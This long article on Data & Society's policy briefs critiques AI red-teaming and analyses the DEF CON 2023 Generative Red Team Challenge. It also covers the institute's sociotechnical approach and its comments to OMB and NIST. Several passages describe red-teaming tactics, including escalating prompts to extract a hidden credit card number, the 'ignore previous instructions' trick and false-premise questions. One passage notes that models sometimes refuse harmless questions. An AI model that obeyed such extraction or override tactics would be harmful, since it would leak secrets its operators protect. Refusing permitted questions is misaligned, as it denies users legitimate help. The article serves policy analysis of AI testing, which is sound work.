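# Data &amp; Society's policy briefs on generative AI and its critique of AI red-teaming

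## The institute and its sociotechnical view of AI

Data & Society is an independent, nonprofit research institute in the United States that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. Since 2023, its researchers have published a series of policy texts on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video, usually in reply to a plain-language prompt. They argue that technical tests alone cannot show whether such a system is safe to use. Much of their argument concerns red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to make a system fail so that its developer can find and fix the flaws. The researchers think red-teaming is worth doing but too narrow to certify a system.

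The researcher danah boyd, who also works at Microsoft Research, founded the institute in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), and since 2020 a written policy has governed which gifts the institute accepts. The 2024 entries in Data & Society's *Funder List* are mostly foundations, including MacArthur, Knight and Open Society, along with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. The funder closest to an AI developer is a technology-ethics laboratory named for both IBM and the University of Notre Dame. The institute's stated goal, in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), is to shift power away from the technology industry and towards communities.

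The institute publishes several kinds of policy text. Policy briefs run to a few pages and usually end with recommendations. Comments respond to government agencies' requests for public advice. In 2023 the institute sent two to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, one on the automated surveillance of workers and one on national priorities for AI. Data & Society's *Annual Report 2023* also lists a written statement to a Senate forum and an open letter, signed with other institutes, that called for Twitter's data interface to stay free for researchers. Staff also write op-eds. Most of these texts cite field research rather than report it, so readers who want the evidence often have to consult an earlier study.

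### From war games to prompts

Red-teaming is older than computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Soviet Union. By the Cold War, American planners were assigning some of their own people to play the enemy and look for weak points. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

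Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Security specialists distinguish it from penetration testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains that a penetration tester actively looks for vulnerabilities in a system, while a red team starts with a particular adversary and maps what that adversary could exploit.

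With language models, the target of red-teaming changed again. Red teams still attack a model's security, but increasingly they try to provoke it into answers that its developer does not want. The most common method is interactive prompting, in which a tester adapts each prompt to the model's previous reply. Suppose the organisers of a test give a model a credit card number and instruct it to keep the number secret. A tester might first ask for the number outright and be refused, then claim to be the card's owner, then ask for a short story in which a character reads the number aloud. The model has failed if the number appears in a reply, but it may still have a weakness even if the number never appears. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the point that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

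The card number is an easy case. If the example were instead "a biased answer", somebody would have to decide which answers are biased. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies readily admit their systems will produce harmful content but rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful, or whether their own staff are the right people to judge.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming". Six months later, the practice was close to national policy. On 4 May 2023, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that seven developers had agreed to open their models to a public test: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The test would take place that August at DEF CON, a large hacker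 convention, where the administration expected thousands of people to examine how well the models matched two federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Also on 4 May, Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

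The plan was attractive partly because the companies volunteered, so it needed no new law. Gillespie and colleagues write that red-teaming also reassured the public, governments and investors. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, the institute's brief on the subject, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) noted that it appealed to groups that otherwise wanted different things, from privacy rules to outright bans. By the end of October, red-teaming was part of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI.

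A week after DEF CON, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), two of them from Data & Society, published an op-ed titled *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* They argued that red-teaming helps with the first of the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safe and effective systems, but cannot satisfy the other four, which cover discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and the right to a human alternative. Their objection rests on a view of technology that the institute set out at length the following spring.

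### A word from the coal mines

After the Second World War, a group of British sociologists who had worked for the military formed the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations. An early client owned a large coal mine and had brought in machinery that could shear off enormous faces of coal. In theory, the machinery should have greatly increased output per worker, but the miners slowed down and many stayed away.

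In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, an explainer that Data & Society published in May 2024, Chen and Metcalf describe what the Tavistock researchers learned by watching and interviewing the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked their own tunnel. The mine paid them by weight, so each team could see at once how it was doing and had rivals to beat. The new machines needed many workers at the same time. Management now measured output in the aggregate, the old team roles lost their use, and the miners lost much of what had held their social world together. The researchers concluded that they could not restore efficiency by changing the machines or the men alone, so they treated the two as a single unit, which they called a "socio-technical system".

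Management scholars kept the hyphen. Scholars in science and technology studies, the tradition in which most of the institute's researchers trained, dropped it.

Chen and Metcalf define a sociotechnical perspective as "viewing society and technology together as one coherent system". This goes further than the truism that technology affects society, which still treats the two as separate. On their account, systems succeed or fail because of how the two interact, so an explanation that leaves out either one is wrong, not just incomplete. They still consider technical analysis necessary for asking whether the code works or the system meets its specification. But if outcomes also depend on the social setting, a developer's responsibility cannot end at release.

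### Three questions and a hospital

The explainer gives policymakers three starting questions: what systems surround the technology, what problem can it actually solve, and what power inequalities are involved?

Chen and Metcalf illustrate the first with Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospital. Sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, is treatable but hard to recognise, and early diagnosis is critical. In 2016 Duke assembled statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians to bring a deep-learning system for detecting it into routine care. Sendak, of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, described successful integrations of this kind as "exceedingly rare", so the project was a hard test of whether a good model could be made useful in practice.

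The designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the operating of the program and interpreting of its output. Once in use, the program altered workflows, upset hierarchies and broke unspoken rules about who tells whom what. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the response to these disruptions "repair" and find that the hospital's rapid response nurses did most of it. The nurses mediated between ranks and drew on what they knew of their colleagues' schedules. The system worked because of both the model and this labour, which few people noticed or valued.

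Chen and Metcalf conclude from this that the hospital needed to train and involve other staff as well as doctors. For regulators, their two-page companion, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, recommends combining audits of technical effectiveness with continuing evaluations of the system in use. The example shows that the nurses' work mattered, but not how much of any benefit to patients came from the nurses rather than the model. It also comes from one hospital and from a study that Data & Society itself published.

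The explainer uses home care to illustrate the second question. To reduce fraud and waste, Congress in 2016 required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their tasks. But much of an aide's work does not divide into discrete tasks. Aides reported feeling watched, and sometimes criminalised, by software that made little sense in their jobs, and a more accurate app would not have solved these problems.

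The third case comes closest to red-teaming. To build a filter for toxic language, OpenAI contracted with a firm in Kenya whose workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hatred by hand. These poorly paid workers read such material so that users would see less of it. Gillespie and colleagues warn of a similar exchange in red-teaming, where testers spend their days prompting models to produce harmful content so that others do not see it.

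### Social scientists in government

Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, published on 15 May 2024, that if the decisive facts lie partly in hierarchies and working habits, a government needs people who know how to study them. They ask the US federal government to hire humanities and social science experts in its AI recruitment drive, including for posts that do not require technical training. They also ask that agencies buying AI require vendors to carry out sociotechnical research and evaluation, and that every guideline and standard for AI assessment, including those of NIST's AI Safety Institute, draw on the same expertise.

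Their best evidence comes from accident investigation. Federal investigators of two autonomous vehicle crashes found that the cars had appropriate safety features but that the human operators had used them rarely or hesitantly. Oduro and Kneese have weaker evidence for their claim that outcomes "significantly increase" when developers use sociotechnical approaches. They cite a handbook chapter on ethical analysis and two books, one on search engines and one on the surveillance of truckers. None of these is a trial that compares systems built with and without those approaches.

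Others see a different shortage. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found that governments were planning rules for which the technical tools did not yet exist. They call for more technical research and talent. By contrast, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard accuracy score, argues that the harms of AI are sociotechnical in origin, so purely technical expertise cannot replace sociotechnical expertise. An agency may well lack both, and Oduro and Kneese give no guidance on how to divide a limited number of posts between the two. Hiring also does not guarantee that research will inform policy. In *Troubling translation* (2025), Oduro, Marwick and colleagues argue from two case studies that research enters policy through working relationships, and that "translating" findings for officials is not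 enough.

### What a regulator could do with it

Testing Sepsis Watch on old patient records would have shown how often it identified sepsis correctly, but nothing about the nurses, who take no part in such a test. Red-teaming the model would have missed them for the same reason. This is the strongest point in the institute's favour, and NIST has tried to act on a similar one.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three scenarios, including a meal planner and a task about television spoilers. NIST evaluated the applications through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. The field tests are meant to capture what people encounter in ordinary use, and NIST expects them to show how often the effects are good or bad, and for whom. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) concluded that all three methods could contribute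 to a single assessment. Part of the sociotechnical programme can therefore become routine measurement. But a tester who asks a chatbot about a television plot has no supervisor, shift to cover or wage at stake, and these were what mattered at Duke and in the mine.

Majumdar and colleagues would widen red-teaming instead. They want red teams to start before anyone builds anything and to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, which is close to Chen and Metcalf's second question. They fault how AI companies practise red-teaming, since the military version always covered the plan and its assumptions.

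Chen and Metcalf concede that "sociotechnical" may be "among the most misunderstood" terms in AI policy. Some official documents leave it undefined, and they suspect that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to take responsibility for. A proposal that standards should take account of "sociotechnical aspects" was dropped during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the final text refers to technical standards.

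Outside critics are blunter about the term "sociotechnical". Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) began reviewing 1,525 articles for *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, and their early impression was that the term had become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Some authors use it to make a technical product look legitimate, often by adding a checklist of social concerns at the end. Others try to change how developers build and audit systems. A critical school uses it to question who holds power, but has trouble turning its critique into workable alternatives. The paper does not count how many articles fall into each group.

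*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) adapts existing design rules to AI. One rule is that users who do not understand an output must be able to ask a human expert, which an inspector can check. An inspector can also check some of what Chen and Metcalf recommend, such as a right of appeal to a human when an algorithm fails. Their advice to discontinue AI that "fails to empirically demonstrate real-world effectiveness" is harder to check because they do not say how much effectiveness is enough or who has to prove it.

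They also want to prohibit AI in decisions on public benefits and in criminal justice, however accurate it is. There may be good reasons for such a ban. But Chen and Metcalf present the sociotechnical perspective as an empirical method and insist that it is not a placeholder for "ethical" or "good". A legislator cannot determine from observation alone which stakes are too high for AI.

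## The 2023 brief on AI red-teaming

Data & Society published its brief on red-teaming on 25 October 2023, about ten weeks after DEF CON and five days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Sorelle Friedler, Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Jacob Metcalf and Brian J. Chen wrote it with a grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. They argue that red-teaming is good at finding specific weaknesses in a technical system but cannot effectively assess the harms that arise once people live and work with it.

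### When red-teaming works

The brief lists four conditions under which red-teaming works and four under which it does not. The two lists largely mirror each other, and the four recommendations follow from them.

Red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure. If a tester obtains private information or gets past a filter for offensive content, nobody will dispute that the attack worked, even if nobody had foreseen the method. But if testers are looking for something like unfairness without a precise, shared definition, the developer can reply to each example that the output was fair. The brief therefore recommends that organisers state openly what an exercise can and cannot assess.

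Red-teaming also works better when outsiders can access the system and read the results. A company that tests in private asks the public to take its word, and the engineers who built a system are poorly placed to imagine how it might surprise them. The brief recommends external access and public disclosure, partly so that other groups can learn from what the testers found. If a company keeps the process closed, the brief advises it to include people far removed from the system's development.

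Red-teaming cannot certify that an AI system is safe, because it covers only what the testers tried. In Siegel Family Endowment's interview *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*, Singh warned that relying on red-teaming alone could create a false sense of safety. The brief recommends combining it with algorithmic impact assessments (documented studies of a system's likely effects on people and communities), external audits by independent parties against stated criteria, and public consultation. *Red Teaming AI*, a February 2024 essay in Tech Policy Press, raises the related worry that loosely defined tests let companies certify their own products.

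The brief's last condition is that the staff, money and lines of responsibility for fixing flaws are in place before the exercise starts, because finding flaws doesn't protect anyone by itself. If the system is already on the market, people it has harmed also need a way to seek redress.

Much of this advice would apply to any safety test. The claim about agreed failures is more specific to red-teaming, and the evidence from DEF CON relates most directly to that claim.

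### The numbers from Las Vegas

The event, called the Generative Red Team Challenge, ran for two and a half days in August 2023. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Eight developers supplied language models: Cohere, Meta and every developer the White House had named in May except Microsoft. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 set challenges as they could. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the challenges came up in random order and independent judges awarded the points.

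Friedler and colleagues report several counts from the event and cite the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, but not all of the counts match the slides.

| | Friedler and colleagues | *Generative Red Team Challenge* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | more than 2,200 | 2,244 |
| Submissions | more than 1,000 for each of 21 challenges | 6,384 in total |
| Credit card challenge | more than 2,000 submissions | 2,350 conversations |
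| Accepted submissions | about half | 2,702 (42%) |

More than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges would make at least 21,000, over three times the number that the organisers counted. The likely explanation is that submissions were confused with conversations. A conversation was any series of messages between a participant and a model, and there were 17,469 of them. A submission was a conversation that the participant sent for grading, believing it had met the challenge. Even for conversations, only six challenges passed 1,000. The acceptance rate is also uncertain by a few points, since the slides give 45.39% beside counts that work out at 42%.

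The organisers' 2024 transparency report, by Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, gives the same number of participants and "over 17,000 conversations" in the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). ITPro Today's article on the report, *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, makes a different error by giving 2,702 as the total number of submissions, when the slides give it as the number accepted.

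The brief's error does not damage its argument, but it hides how unevenly participants spread their effort across the challenges. The organisers labelled each challenge with the principles from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that it tested. All five of the least popular challenges carried the label for algorithmic discrimination, and none of the six most popular did. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the one on overcorrection, in which a model treats a majority and a minority group inconsistently, drew 191. The event therefore produced the least data on some of the institute's main concerns.

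### A card number and a ranking of people

In the credit card challenge, participants had to extract a hidden number from the model, so a judge could check each submission by comparing digits. If the model had made up a number, the digits would not match and the submission would fail. More than half of the submissions succeeded, according to ITPro Today.

Another challenge asked participants to make a model assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others. The organisers explained that "valuable" could mean general importance, deservingness of human rights, or moral worth. This definition reduces the room for disagreement between judges but doesn't remove it. Suppose a participant asks whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a patient of 20 or one of 80, and the model chooses the younger. One judge might read this as an assertion that old people matter less,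 while another might read it as ordinary triage, which ranks patients by expected benefit, not moral worth.

Judges accepted 24% of submissions to this challenge. The models may have guarded human equality better than they guarded card numbers, but participants may also have misjudged what would count, or judges may have applied a stricter standard. The organisers had trouble grading submissions a month earlier, at a trial event at Howard University. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the group's founder, Sven Cattell, recalls that he could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that final grades needed more than one person.

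The contrast is still one of degree. Almost anyone would say a model has failed if it states outright that some ethnic group deserves fewer rights, and a red team can find such failures. Two months before the brief appeared, Alan Mislove of the White House science office argued in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to find bias, discrimination and privacy risks as well as security risks. The organisers were still analysing the results when he wrote, but the accepted submissions support his claim to the extent that participants found examples.

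Individual examples are less useful when the harm is a pattern. At DEF CON in 2022, Cattell showed visitors 1,000 generated images of "surgeons" and 1,000 of "nurses" to demonstrate the bias in an image model. A single picture of a male surgeon would not have shown that bias. Friedler and colleagues' claim that red-teaming is not an effective way to assess fairness is strongest for harms of this sort, which an observer can see only by comparing many outputs.

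### What an acceptance rate measures

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so "about half of all submissions" is a share of claimed successes, not of all conversations. Judges confirmed 42% of the claimed successes, or about 15% of all 17,469 conversations.

Neither figure measures the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make the models fail, and the top three each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Skill also affected the results, as the three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, compared with 42% overall. The figures also don't reflect severity, since an invented mountain range and a leaked card number each count as one accepted submission. To estimate harm in ordinary use, a researcher would need to take a representative sample of ordinary conversations, count the harmful replies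 and judge how serious they were.

The overall rate does not describe any particular product either. According to the transparency report, as reprinted by OODA Loop, some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The published data did not label the outputs by developer.

A contest can also understate the danger to people who are not attacking anything. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the model described large, high-quality reserves, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators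 should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. A mistaken user could trigger this failure without trying, but the contest does not show how often that happens.

The organisers changed the format in 2024. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that single examples can show an investigator where to look but are not a proper evaluation, since a developer can dismiss each one as a fluke. Participants now had to submit a dataset showing a statistical tendency towards the bad behaviour. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the second event as less flashy and more procedural. The new format dealt with the problem of single examples, though a tendency found under test conditions still has to be related to what users actually ask.

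### Failures that nobody listed

Friedler and colleagues write that the exercise ruled out finding unknown unknowns, the failures that nobody thought to test for, because its challenges were specific and fixed in advance. Some participants told them that it therefore did not meet the definition of red-teaming. The contest awarded points for 21 kinds of failure, which gave participants no reason to pursue any others.

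Cattell's account of the event's origins includes an example of what such a contest can miss. At his 2022 demonstration, a visitor who was trying to reproduce the bias experiment typed "good nurses" into an image generator and got sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. She had not attacked the model, and nobody had asked her to find a harmless phrase that produced indecent images. For Cattell, the biggest risk of generative AI was that a model might do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

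"Ruled out" is a little strong, though. One of the 21 challenges asked for a harmful response obtained by any technique not on the organisers' handout, which rewarded new methods and left the harm itself fairly open. The fixed list limited what participants could score, but the organisers kept the transcripts, so later readers could still find something new in them. The organisers' own analysis found that people who share their preferences or personal details in a normal, chatty way can unintentionally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear, which no challenge had asked participants to show.

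The brief calls for clear definitions of failure and for open participation to bring unexpected failures to light, but these aims are in tension. DEF CON was unusually open and had clear definitions, yet according to the brief it could not find unexpected failures. The survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes the same trade-off, in which vague instructions avoid steering testers towards the organisers' priorities but may yield little that is relevant to real use. An organiser could run a free exploration first and a scored test afterwards, but the brief does not discuss how to divide the effort between them.

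### How much the evidence can carry

The authors base their findings on ongoing fieldwork, interviews and secondary research. They do not say how many people they interviewed, and they quote none of them. The only exercise the brief describes in detail is DEF CON. Its main observation about the experts there is that nearly every conversation centered on what AI red-teaming includes and how to do it, which Singh and colleagues had already reported in their August op-ed. They also wrote in the op-ed that the closing session included a broad discussion of whether to call the exercise red-teaming at all. These are credible reports from people who were present, but a reader cannot tell how widely others shared the doubts.

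One of the observers also had a stake in the event. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, whose researchers attended alongside those from Data & Society, runs the AI Vulnerability Database, where Blili-Hamelin worked. The op-ed discloses that the database was a community partner of the challenge, but the brief mentions only that the alliance's researchers were there. According to AI Village, one of the database's members helped write the first proposals, and several wrote most of the challenges for a trial in March 2023. A partner has some reason to speak well of its own event, so this interest is more likely to have influenced the brief's praise than its criticism.

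That praise is for the event's openness, which the authors suggest could become a norm for AI red-teaming. They leave out what the companies obtained in return for taking part, which is a serious omission in a brief about accountability. According to Cattell, the organisers agreed to anonymise the models and to wait until six months after DEF CON to disclose findings. The public could learn how the eight models performed as a group, but not which company's model revealed the card number.

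Some of the argument, such as the point that no test can guarantee safety, needs no fieldwork. But the authors also write that red-teaming is less effective than other approaches at assessing nuanced sociotechnical vulnerabilities, a claim that needs comparative evidence. Nobody at DEF CON carried out an impact assessment or an audit of the same models, so the event cannot show that either would have done better. The interviews continued, and the fuller study, *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), appeared about sixteen months after the brief.

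### Replies and parallel findings

Two days after the brief was published, Jiahao Chen (not the Chen who co-wrote it) responded with a piece titled "Red Teaming Is about Assurance, Not Accountability". In engineering, assurance is evidence that a system behaves as its developer claims. Accountability means that somebody must answer for the system when it does not. A red team can supply that evidence but cannot compel anyone to answer for the system.

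The brief's subtitle refers to using red-teaming "for AI accountability", but the brief also calls for audits, regulation and redress, which suggests that red-teaming is not expected to provide accountability by itself. In his interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Singh described a division of labour in which a company evaluates its model, a regulator or public forum judges whether it did so properly, and the courts hear people who believe that the regulator failed them. Red-teaming would be part of the company's evaluation.

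The most detailed academic treatment came from Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites the brief twice and says that some of its own findings agree with the brief's. The researchers examined six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers, which they sorted by the kind of risk involved. People agree on the definition and danger of a "consentive" risk, such as the leaking of private information, but dispute those of a "dissentive" risk, such as hate speech, which has many definitions. The credit card challenge involves a consentive risk and the ranking of people a dissentive one, though the paper stresses that real risks lie on a spectrum.

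Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Most of the research therefore addressed the kind of problem for which Friedler and colleagues consider red-teaming least suitable. Feffer and colleagues instead worry that developers spend too much effort suppressing outputs that are acceptable in some contexts, which can make a model refuse harmless questions, while risks that everyone recognises get less attention.

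Their six cases support the brief's condition about follow-up. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model, and the fixes were often reported too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. The cases also count in red-teaming's favour, since each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The study is only partly independent of the brief's evidence because DEF CON was one of the six cases. The authors could also examine only what organisers had chosen to publish.

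CSET reached similar conclusions after a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. In its analysis, which does not name the brief, CSET describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions and warns that people often mistake an indicator of failure for a guarantee of safety. On this view, red-teaming as currently practised cannot give concrete assurances about a model's safety, which casts doubt on its use for assurance as well as accountability.

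CSET is more hopeful than the brief that better measurement would help. It suggests testing each model with and without its safeguards to see what they contribute, and measuring how much a prompt has to change before it gets past them. Both proposals suit the credit card challenge, where a tester can tell when the safeguard has failed, better than the ranking of people.

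## Submissions to the White House and NIST

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation and under controlled conditions. Under the order, dedicated teams usually do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws that include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition is broader than the usual security definition, which centres on imitating an attacker.

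The order gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and produce guidelines for developers' red-team tests.

The reporting requirement was narrower than the definition of red-teaming. Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report red-team results to the government. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone make weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual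 events, and self-replication. This list omitted discriminatory outputs, which the definition included. The requirement also did not specify any test result that would block a model's release.

The institute's staff had wanted prohibitions as well as tests. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists an op-ed by Brian Chen and two co-authors arguing that the order "must ban" certain practices. A later op-ed by Friedler, Chen and the institute's executive director, Janet Haven, credits the order with introducing accountability for AI. It gives equal credit to a draft memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies operate.

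### Rules for the government's own AI

OMB published the draft two days after the order. It covered AI that federal agencies use themselves, including generative AI, and singled out uses that affect people's rights or safety. For those uses, an agency had to follow minimum practices, such as assessing the likely impact, testing the system in realistic conditions and consulting the people affected, or stop using the system.

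Friedler and Chen wrote Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023). They particularly liked the list in OMB's draft of uses presumed to affect rights, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They wrote that OMB had in effect already done the risk assessment, so an agency would not have to establish from scratch that such a system could do harm.

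Most of Friedler and Chen's requests were about loopholes in the draft. It required consultation only "to the extent practicable", and they expected short-staffed agencies to decide that public meetings were not practicable. It also let officials waive the minimum practices. Friedler and Chen wanted to prohibit waivers for six of these, including impact assessment, real-world testing and monitoring for discrimination. They also opposed separate purchasing rules for generative AI, because the draft's definition of AI already covered it.

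Their most technical argument concerned explanations of AI decisions. According to a footnote in the draft, exact explanations are often infeasible. Friedler and Chen replied that an exact explanation would have to describe the whole system again, which would help nobody. A person refused a benefit needs the main reasons, which lenders already have to give when they refuse credit. The comment points to free software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. It is easier to see how this would work for a loan model, which weighs named facts such as income, than for a system that writes prose.

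OMB published the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024. It published its reasons alongside the text in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

| What the institute requested | Final memorandum |
|---|---|
| Keep the duty to stop using AI that fails the minimum practices | Kept |
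| Delete "to the extent practicable" from the consultation rule | Deleted, but agencies need wider public feedback only "where appropriate" |
| Put six practices beyond waiver | Not adopted; officials must recertify waivers every year and publish a summary |
| Add a practice on data privacy | Not adopted |
| Apply the practices to federal grants | Not adopted; OMB considered grants outside its scope |

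OMB also declined requests to prohibit particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. Agencies were to weigh benefits against risks instead.

Haven (2024) was cautiously optimistic in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed*. She wrote that the weakest part of the policy may be the discretion of each agency's chief AI officer, who grants waivers. She also wrote that the memorandum governs only federal agencies, so it would take legislation to bind companies.

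### Who changed the text?

The record does not show whose comment persuaded OMB to delete "to the extent practicable", though the deletion looks like a success for the institute. OMB received 208 submissions, and its explanation of the changes does not name the organisations that suggested them. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) sets out requests that several groups, including Data & Society, had made. When the final text appeared, Public Citizen welcomed the consultation rule in *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights* as something it had called for. The privacy group EPIC also said in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that the text included practices it had championed.

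There is better evidence that Friedler influenced the policy from inside the government. Before she co-wrote the comment, she had worked in the White House science office, where she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to the OMB memorandum itself. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) identifies sentences that the Blueprint and the memorandum share, for instance on testing a system in its real-world context. Executive Order 14110 is further evidence of the link, because it directed OMB to include practices derived from the Blueprint.

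This history fits Oduro and colleagues' argument in "Troubling translation" about the importance of relationships. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, so they are partly explaining the value of work like their own. The argument is also uncomfortable for the institute because it wants the public to have more say, and few members of the public have relationships like a former colleague at OMB.

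The Blueprint had a principle on data privacy, but the memorandum has no matching protections. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already provided the necessary protections. They add that a different office within OMB handles privacy.

### One model, many uses

On 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) asked the public for help with its tasks under the order. Serena Oduro, Jacob Metcalf, Ranjit Singh, Briana Vecchione and Meg Young responded for Data & Society on 2 February 2024, the last day for comments.

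Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) makes seven recommendations. Two are that NIST should keep the sociotechnical focus of its framework when it turns to generative AI, and that it should define the harms broadly. Another calls for many professions to take part in governing AI, and a fourth for alliances with standards bodies abroad, partly because models work worse in languages with little training data. The other three cover existing forms of assessment, audits and red-teaming.

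The case for a broad definition of harm starts from the fact that nobody can list all the places where people will use a general-purpose large language model, or all the groups it will affect. The same model may draft job advertisements for one customer and answer medical questions for another. An assessor can make such a list for a conventional system such as Sepsis Watch, which covered one disease at one hospital with a known staff.

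The authors suggest involving more people over a longer period, through panels with affected communities, design workshops, crowdsourced audits and repeated surveys after release. Because prompts are in ordinary language, members of the public can find flaws without technical training, which was rarely possible in computer security. The authors also want a platform that would show how different models answer the same prompt, and they expect spotting patterns in bad outputs to become a profession.

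More participants will think of more uses, but they will still miss some. The comment also recommends several established documents and argues that they need no overhaul. Some, such as the model card, record how developers built a model and which uses they advise against. But an algorithmic impact assessment requires a known setting, which a general-purpose model lacks.

OMB's memorandum suggests avoiding this problem by assessing each use when an organisation adopts the model. In its reply to commenters, OMB gives the example of a system that summarises text. Testing it for news articles is a different task from testing it for veterans' benefit applications. The agency knows which use it intends, even if the developer does not. This approach leaves out harms that arise when people use a chatbot on their own, with no agency or employer to assess the use.

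### Benchmarks and access

The order asked NIST for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. In its comment, the institute warns against relying on them. Its main objection is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark can show that one model outscores another without showing that either is suitable for a given job, and the institute argues that harm arises when a model is used for a particular job. If developers needed a good score to sell a model, they would also have a reason to train it for the test.

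The submission also says that some well-known datasets contain harmful material. One example it gives is NIST's own set of police photographs for testing face recognition, which included minors. This is a good reason to clean up datasets, but validity is a separate question, since a benchmark with clean data could still measure the wrong thing.

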